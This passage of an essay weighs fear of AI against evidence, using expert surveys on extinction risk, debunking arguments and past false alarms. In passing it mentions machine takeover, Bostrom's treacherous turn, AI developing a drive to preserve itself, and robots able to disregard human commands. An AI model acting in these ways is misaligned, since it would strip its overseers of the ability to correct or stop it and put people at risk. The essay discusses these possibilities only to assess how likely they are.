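Złotowski, Yogeeswaran and Bartneck (2017), in *Can we control it?*, showed Americans a video of robots performing various tasks. They presented the robots to some viewers as autonomous and able to disregard human commands, and to others as able only to obey. Viewers in the first group rated robots in general as more threatening, both to human identity and to jobs, resources and safety. They also disliked robots more and more strongly opposed robotics research. Both kinds of threat helped explain this hostility, but the threat to jobs, resources and safety often explained more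 of it.

So the wish to be unique is at most part of the explanation. A robot that can ignore orders is more dangerous than one that can't, and viewers who worried about safety were responding to a relevant fact. They had less reason to draw conclusions about robots in general from one video.

Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Fears about artificial intelligence across 20 countries and six domains of application*, surveyed 10,000 people, 500 in each country, about AI working as doctors, judges, managers, care workers, religious workers and journalists. People feared AI more in a job when they thought the job needed psychological traits that AI couldn't have. Cultural differences in what people thought each job needed and what they thought AI could have predicted which countries feared AI in which jobs. This is mostly a fear of machines that are worse than people at something important, so it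 has more to do with abdication than with superior machines. The fear is reasonable if people are right about what the job needs and what AI lacks.

### When origins count against a belief

The genetic fallacy is the mistake of rejecting a belief just because of how people came to hold it. The chemist August Kekulé said he thought of benzene's ring structure while dreaming of a snake biting its own tail. Benzene is in fact a ring, and chemists have much better evidence for this than his dream.

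A debunking explanation counts against a belief when the person has no other grounds for it. Suppose a man thinks his train leaves at 9:40, then notices he read last year's timetable. The train may still leave at 9:40, but he no longer has much reason to think so.

Some people who fear machines are in this man's position. Anyone who expects a clever machine to rule us because clever people have always ruled has a poor reason, since the colonizers in Cave's history took power with ships and guns and claimed to be more intelligent to justify it. But Nick Bostrom and Stuart Russell argue from premises about goals and power, which readers can examine without knowing anything about Plato. Geraci's comparison doesn't refute their arguments either, because nuclear war also resembles the Book of Revelation and is a real danger.

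A critic could reply that these arguments only seem convincing because we grew up with the story. That may be true, and it gives readers good reason to be careful with any step that the story could make seem more plausible than it is. One example is the step from being intelligent to wanting power, where Steven Pinker thinks people project their own urge to dominate onto machines. A reader who checks that step and still finds it convincing has no further reason to worry about the story's origins.

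Calm about machine intelligence, like fear of it, can have causes other than evidence. The psychologists Erik Santoro and Benoît Monin found in 2023 that people who had just learned about advances in AI rated distinctively human attributes as more essential to being human. This shift lets people go on feeling special whatever machines learn to do, so it could keep them calm about losing their standing even if they really were losing it. Computer makers in the 1950s had a commercial reason to tell the public that their machines only followed orders. Some people who now say the danger is exaggerated own shares in AI companies, and many more would like that to be true.

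None of this refutes the people who are calm, for the same reason that Geraci's book doesn't refute Bostrom. If we discount fear that comes from films, we should also discount calm that comes from wishful thinking, and the arguments on each side are then about as strong as before.

### What AI researchers expect

Experts disagreed about the risk of a machine takeover long before ChatGPT. AI Impacts' *Michie Survey* describes a 1972 poll of 67 British and American computer scientists working in or close to machine intelligence. Among those who rated the risk that intelligent machines would ultimately take over human affairs, about half called it negligible, most of the others called it substantial, and a few called it overwhelming. Most also expected machine intelligence to enhance human intellectual and cultural life rather than cause it to wither.

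Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, reported a survey from 2012 and 2013 that asked how high-level machine intelligence would affect humanity in the long run. They defined it as a machine that can do most human professions at least as well as a typical person. On average, respondents gave an 18 percent chance of an existential catastrophe and a further 13 percent chance of an outcome that was bad on balance.

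But 115 of the 170 responses came from people who had attended conferences that Müller or Bostrom had organized or hosted. People from the conferences on artificial general intelligence put the chance of existential catastrophe at 24 percent, compared with 8 percent among the most cited AI authors and 6 percent among members of a Greek AI association. Only 29 of the 100 most cited authors and about one in ten members of the Greek association replied.

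AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, has since run much larger surveys, the latest conducted in December 2024 and published in September 2026. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on a Hungarian news site, the group wrote to 19,874 addresses of researchers who had published at six leading venues, and analyzed 1,580 replies. The table compares the results with the earlier polls. The 2023 figures are the ones Kestin and Soares used as a comparison for their Harvard audience.

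| Survey | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1972 | Risk of an ultimate takeover by machines | About half "negligible", most others "substantial" |
| 2012–13 | Chance of existential catastrophe if high-level machine intelligence exists | Mean 18% |
| 2023 | Chance that AI causes extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power | Median 5%, mean 16.2% |
| December 2024 | Same as in 2023 | Median 10%, mean 18.3% |

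The median doubled in a little over a year, but the mean rose by only about two points. Many people answer such questions with round numbers like 5 or 10 percent, so a small shift in opinion can move the median from 5 to 10. When AI Impacts combined three versions of the question, 51 percent of researchers gave at least a 10 percent chance, and 26 percent gave at least a 25 percent chance.

The researchers' answers about timing are hard to reconcile. They gave machines an even chance of doing every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042. But when AI Impacts asked when every *occupation* could be automated, the date was 2098. A machine that can do every task can presumably do every job, which means many of the researchers can't have had a settled view about either date.

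Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the questions in an earlier round of the survey and declined to take part. He told Scientific American that many of them came from an "AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective" (*AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*). If many other skeptics also refused, the results are too gloomy.

In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, Katja Grace, who leads the surveys, answers that the 2023 invitation mentioned only the future of AI progress, and that about 95 percent of people who began the survey finished it. Respondents who had thought "a little" or "very little" about the social impact of smarter-than-human machines gave a median of 5 percent, the same as everyone else. This is strong evidence that committed activists didn't produce the result. But it is an odd reason to trust the number, since we normally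 trust experts on a question partly because they have thought about it.

Extinction isn't most researchers' main worry. In the 2024 survey, 83 percent thought that AI making false information easier to spread deserved substantial or extreme concern, while 46 percent said this about a powerful AI with badly chosen goals. Portfolio mentions another survey, of more than 4,000 AI researchers, in which only 3 percent named existential risk as their chief concern in answer to an open-ended question. A person can, without contradiction, put the chance of extinction at 10 percent and worry more about misinformation, which is already happening.

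### Why the experts disagree

In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) surveyed 111 people who worked in machine learning or had studied it at graduate level. Their beliefs fell into two clusters. Some saw AI as a controllable tool and tended to think that future AIs would have no goals of their own, that people could always switch them off and that talk of catastrophe was exaggerated. The others saw advanced AI as an agent that might develop a drive to preserve itself.

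The less worried respondents also knew less about the arguments for worrying. Sixty-three percent of all respondents had never heard of instrumental convergence, an idea central to the case for danger, or had heard only the name. Severin Field concluded that advocates of AI safety should begin by explaining their basic concepts.

The survey doesn't show that learning the concepts makes people worry, though the advice may still be good. People who are already worried have more reason to read about the subject, and people who aren't may have reasons that have nothing to do with unfamiliarity, just as astronomers don't reject astrology because they can't define its technical terms. The sample was also small, with about ten safety researchers, most of them recruited through a fellowship program that Field belonged to. The safety researchers tended to know somewhat less about the harder parts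 of ordinary machine learning.

The groups may disagree less than their slogans suggest. Seventy-seven percent agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43 percent agreed that such risks are generally overstated. At least 20 percent must therefore have agreed with both, which is a sensible position.

Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a long discussion in April and May 2023 between 11 people who were concerned about AI and 11 skeptics. Nine of the skeptics were superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting world events. By the end, the concerned group still put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20 percent, and the skeptics put it at 0.12 percent. This suggests that the groups did not disagree only because they had heard different arguments.

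### Whom a layperson should believe

In a 2023 New York Times essay, Yuval Noah Harari, Tristan Harris and Aza Raskin compared AI to an airplane that nobody would board because half of its engineers think it has at least a 10 percent chance of crashing. The comparison is effective, but AI researchers have never seen a superintelligence, whereas aircraft engineers have studied thousands of flights and many crashes. AI researchers know how to train a model, but whether it could destroy humanity also depends on weapons, politics and economics, about which they may know no more than other educated people.

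Grace accepts that the forecasts are probably unreliable, but argues that the surveys still show that some people who work in AI are worried about extinction. Many people used to say that nobody in the field was, which would have been a good reason for the public to relax if it had been true.

A layperson could also average the experts' views. If we give the skeptics and the concerned group an even chance of being right, the average of the skeptics' 0.12 percent and the concerned group's 20 percent is about 10 percent. Even if we give the concerned group only one chance in ten, the weighted average is about 2.1 percent, almost 18 times the skeptics' figure. Someone who is unsure which experts to trust should therefore be a good deal more worried than the skeptics are. But anyone could raise the average by naming a larger number, so the method works only for people whose judgment we have independent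 reason to respect.

The number of experts on each side matters less than it seems. If fifty people are worried because they read Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, their worry adds little evidence to his unless they checked his reasoning themselves. Readers also need to know what a number refers to. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts judged that 18 of 24 risks each had more than a 10 percent chance of leading to catastrophe within five years. But a loss of more than $100 billion counted as a catastrophe, and Hurricane Katrina cost more than that.

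Some of the most alarming estimates come from people with a stake in the subject. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, said that the people building AI earnestly believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade (Los Angeles Times, *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?*, 2026). In the same week, Paul Christiano wrote of a "meaningful risk" of irreversibly losing control in the very near term (Chivers, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*, 2026).

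A stake in AI can lead people to overstate or understate its danger. A warning that a product might end the world makes the product sound impressive, and safety researchers would have less to do if AI were safe. But employees with shares in an AI company could lose a fortune if governments took such warnings seriously, and Coxon gave up his job. These motives are hard to weigh against each other, so it is more useful to check whether people without the same stake agree.

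AI Impacts thinks its sample probably underrepresents researchers at the leading companies, which now publish much less, so company marketing can hardly explain the median of 10 percent. AI experts also aren't generally hostile to their field. In a 2025 Pew survey that Portfolio cites, 56 percent of American AI experts expected AI to have a positive effect on the country over the next twenty years, compared with 17 percent of the public.

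So a layperson has good reason to reject both the claim that no serious person is worried and the claim that the experts expect doom. The surveys are a reason to take the danger seriously, but they can't establish whether the chance is 1 percent or 20 percent.

### Earlier false alarms

People have been predicting intelligent machines for a long time, and they have often been wrong. In 1957 the economist and AI pioneer Herbert Simon predicted that within ten years a computer would be the world chess champion and would discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem. In the 1972 poll, 18 people apparently expected machines as intelligent as adult humans within 20 years. (Müller and Bostrom print the poll's figures as percentages, but they add up to 62, so they are probably numbers of people.)

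More recent forecasts have failed too. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) had settled five well-known predictions by September 2026 and marked four as missed, including Elon Musk's prediction that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. The site picks the most prominent predictions, so its score is weak evidence about forecasters in general.

A forecast can miss its date and still be right about what will happen. Simon predicted a computer chess champion within ten years, and it took 40. In 1996 a computer program proved the Robbins conjecture, an algebra problem from the 1930s, and nobody doubts the importance of the theorems that AI proved in 2026. The ledger also lists as a miss the forecast that AI would write 90 percent of code by 2025. Anthropic reported that Claude wrote more than 90 percent of the company's own code in September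 2026. The original prediction was still wrong, because it was about code in general, but the missed deadline didn't show that nothing of the sort was coming.

Recently, forecasters have more often underestimated the speed of AI progress than overestimated it. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reported that the median expert saw a 60 percent chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize problem by 2040. These are seven famous problems in mathematics, each with a million-dollar prize. In 2026, AI helped to prove one of them, the Riemann hypothesis. In AI Impacts' surveys, the date by which machines have an even chance of doing every task better than people moved from 2061 in the 2016 survey to 2042 in the 2024 survey.

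Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of progress. Superforecasters and the public underestimated it most, and AI experts underestimated it too. Leaders of AI companies were a little too optimistic, since what they promised within six months tended to take between six and 18. On this evidence, the people with the largest stake had the best record, but they were forecasting what their own companies would build, which doesn't make them good judges of how dangerous it is. The superforecasters' poor record on AI progress weakens the case for trusting their very low estimates of the danger, because those estimates depend partly on how fast AI improves.

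Some forecasters have erred in both directions. *AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025 by Kokotajlo and others, described an intelligence explosion in 2027. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress had been about 65 percent as fast as predicted, a figure later revised to 75 percent. METR then published an estimate of how much AI was speeding up AI development at Anthropic. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated that, if METR was right, this speed-up was five months ahead of the scenario.

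Simon's mistake doesn't help us judge forecasts of harm, because machines haven't yet surpassed people at nearly all intellectual work. Suppose an engineer says every year that the water behind a dam will reach the top by spring, and that the dam will break if it does. If the water never gets that high, the villagers learn that the reservoir fills slowly, but they still don't know whether the dam would hold.

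Some predictions of harm did get a proper test. Many people in the 1960s expected computers to cause permanent mass unemployment, but employment grew over the following decades as computers became widespread. In *The Population Bomb* (1968), the biologist Paul Ehrlich predicted that hundreds of millions of people would starve to death in the 1970s, but famines killed far fewer. Failures like these are a good reason to be skeptical at first of predictions of disaster and to ask for a specific argument. They count for less once someone has given one, because Ehrlich's mistake about food doesn't show which premise, if any, is false in an argument about machines.

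The failure of all past predictions of human extinction is also weak evidence that we are safe, because nobody would be here to count one that had come true. People can look instead for smaller disasters that ought to come first if the danger is real, such as machines that escape control and kill thousands. None has occurred, which is mildly reassuring about the machines we have had so far, but Bostrom's treacherous turn would come without such a warning.

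Finally, an alarm may look false because people acted on it. Before January 1, 2000, programmers warned that computers storing years as two digits would mistake 2000 for 1900. Governments and companies spent hundreds of billions of dollars on repairs, and very little went wrong. Some people concluded that the danger had been exaggerated, and they may have been partly right, since some countries that spent much less also had few problems. But programmers had fixed many real faults, and it is hard to say how much damage those faults would have caused.
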